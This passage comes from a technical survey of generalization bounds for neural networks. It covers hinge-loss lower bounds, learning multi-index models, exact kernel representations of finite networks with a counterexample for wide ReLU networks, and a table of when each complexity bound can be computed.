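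For k = d/16, any linear model on N fixed features bounded by 1, with a weight vector of length at most B, has a hinge loss of at least ½ − √N·B/(2^k √2) for some choice of the relevant coordinates. With k = 51, a loss below ¼ requires √N·B to exceed about 8 × 10¹⁴. Gradient descent needs a network and a sample of only polynomial size, although the exponent in the theorem is large. The polynomial sample size requires the bias towards all-equal coordinates, since for uniformly random inputs the framework gives a sample size of order d^k.

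The main proof uses the directions from the first gradient step, which limits what the theory can explain. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a network can learn targets that depend on a few hidden directions, using about d examples and about d² time, which is optimal to leading order. In that analysis, reaching this optimum requires training the first layer for more than a constant number of steps, because repeated steps gradually filter out the sampling noise.

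### Exact representations of finite networks

In *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) expand the activation functions in Hermite polynomials instead of using a Taylor approximation. They write a finite network as an inner product of two feature vectors, one computed from the weights and one from the input. If these have norms of at most ψ and φ, they give the complexity as φψ/√n. The formula does not involve the initial weights or a minimum width. For ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms close to 1, they conclude that the complexity is at most about 1/√n.

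That conclusion fails for wide networks on high-dimensional inputs. When the n inputs are orthonormal and the hidden layer has at least 2n neurons, then for any random signs there are first-layer weights that send the inputs with sign +1 to orthogonal unit vectors and the other inputs to zero. The nonzero entries of these unit vectors are ±1/√M, where M is a power of two between n and 2n. After the ReLU, an output layer of length 1 can add up the positive entries with equal weights, which gives at least ½ on every input with sign +1 and 0 on the rest. All spectral norms are at most 1, yet the complexity is at least ¼ for every n. The general bound φψ/√n can hold for these networks only if φψ grows with the width or the input dimension.

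Shilton and colleagues also give an exact model of the change in a network's output after a weight step of limited size. The model's kernel contains covariances of all derivatives of the activation function, and the tangent kernel is its first-order approximation. The complexity of the change is again a product of two norm bounds divided by √n.

A third formula expresses the effect of one gradient step exactly as a sum over training examples. Its kernel depends on the weight step and contains terms that combine several training examples. Replacing the weights after the step with those before it removes the dependence on the step, but this approximation is reasonable only for small steps.

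### What one can compute, and when

The linearised class is the easiest to evaluate, because yᵀH⁻¹y can be computed from the training data and the initial weights alone. The table compares how easy the other classes are to evaluate.

| Class | Needed to evaluate the bound | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order class | Q and the training inputs | for any chosen Q | yes, from the final weights |
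| Sequence of feature maps | length of each step, trace of each H_t | only if the features are fixed in advance | only as a heuristic |
| Loss path kernel, 2023 | extreme kernel values over all training sets | no | no, only estimates from further samples |
| Loss path kernel, 2025 | loss gradients of all training examples along the path | no | Γ yes, the remainder no |
| Gradient directions | the data distribution | only for distributions known exactly | no |
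| Exact representation | limits on the weight matrices | for any chosen limits | yes, but the simple ReLU version fails |

The second-order class is harder to use before training than the table suggests. No closed formula like yᵀH⁻¹y gives the Q needed to fit the labels, because the output is quadratic in the weight changes. As with B, one can prove the bound for a grid of Q values in advance and then compute Q from the trained weights.

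Γ can be computed without held-out data, and Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring it to decide when to stop training or to compare architectures. Computing it exactly requires the gradient norm of every training example at every step, which in their two-layer experiment means 32 million gradients for 4,000 images.
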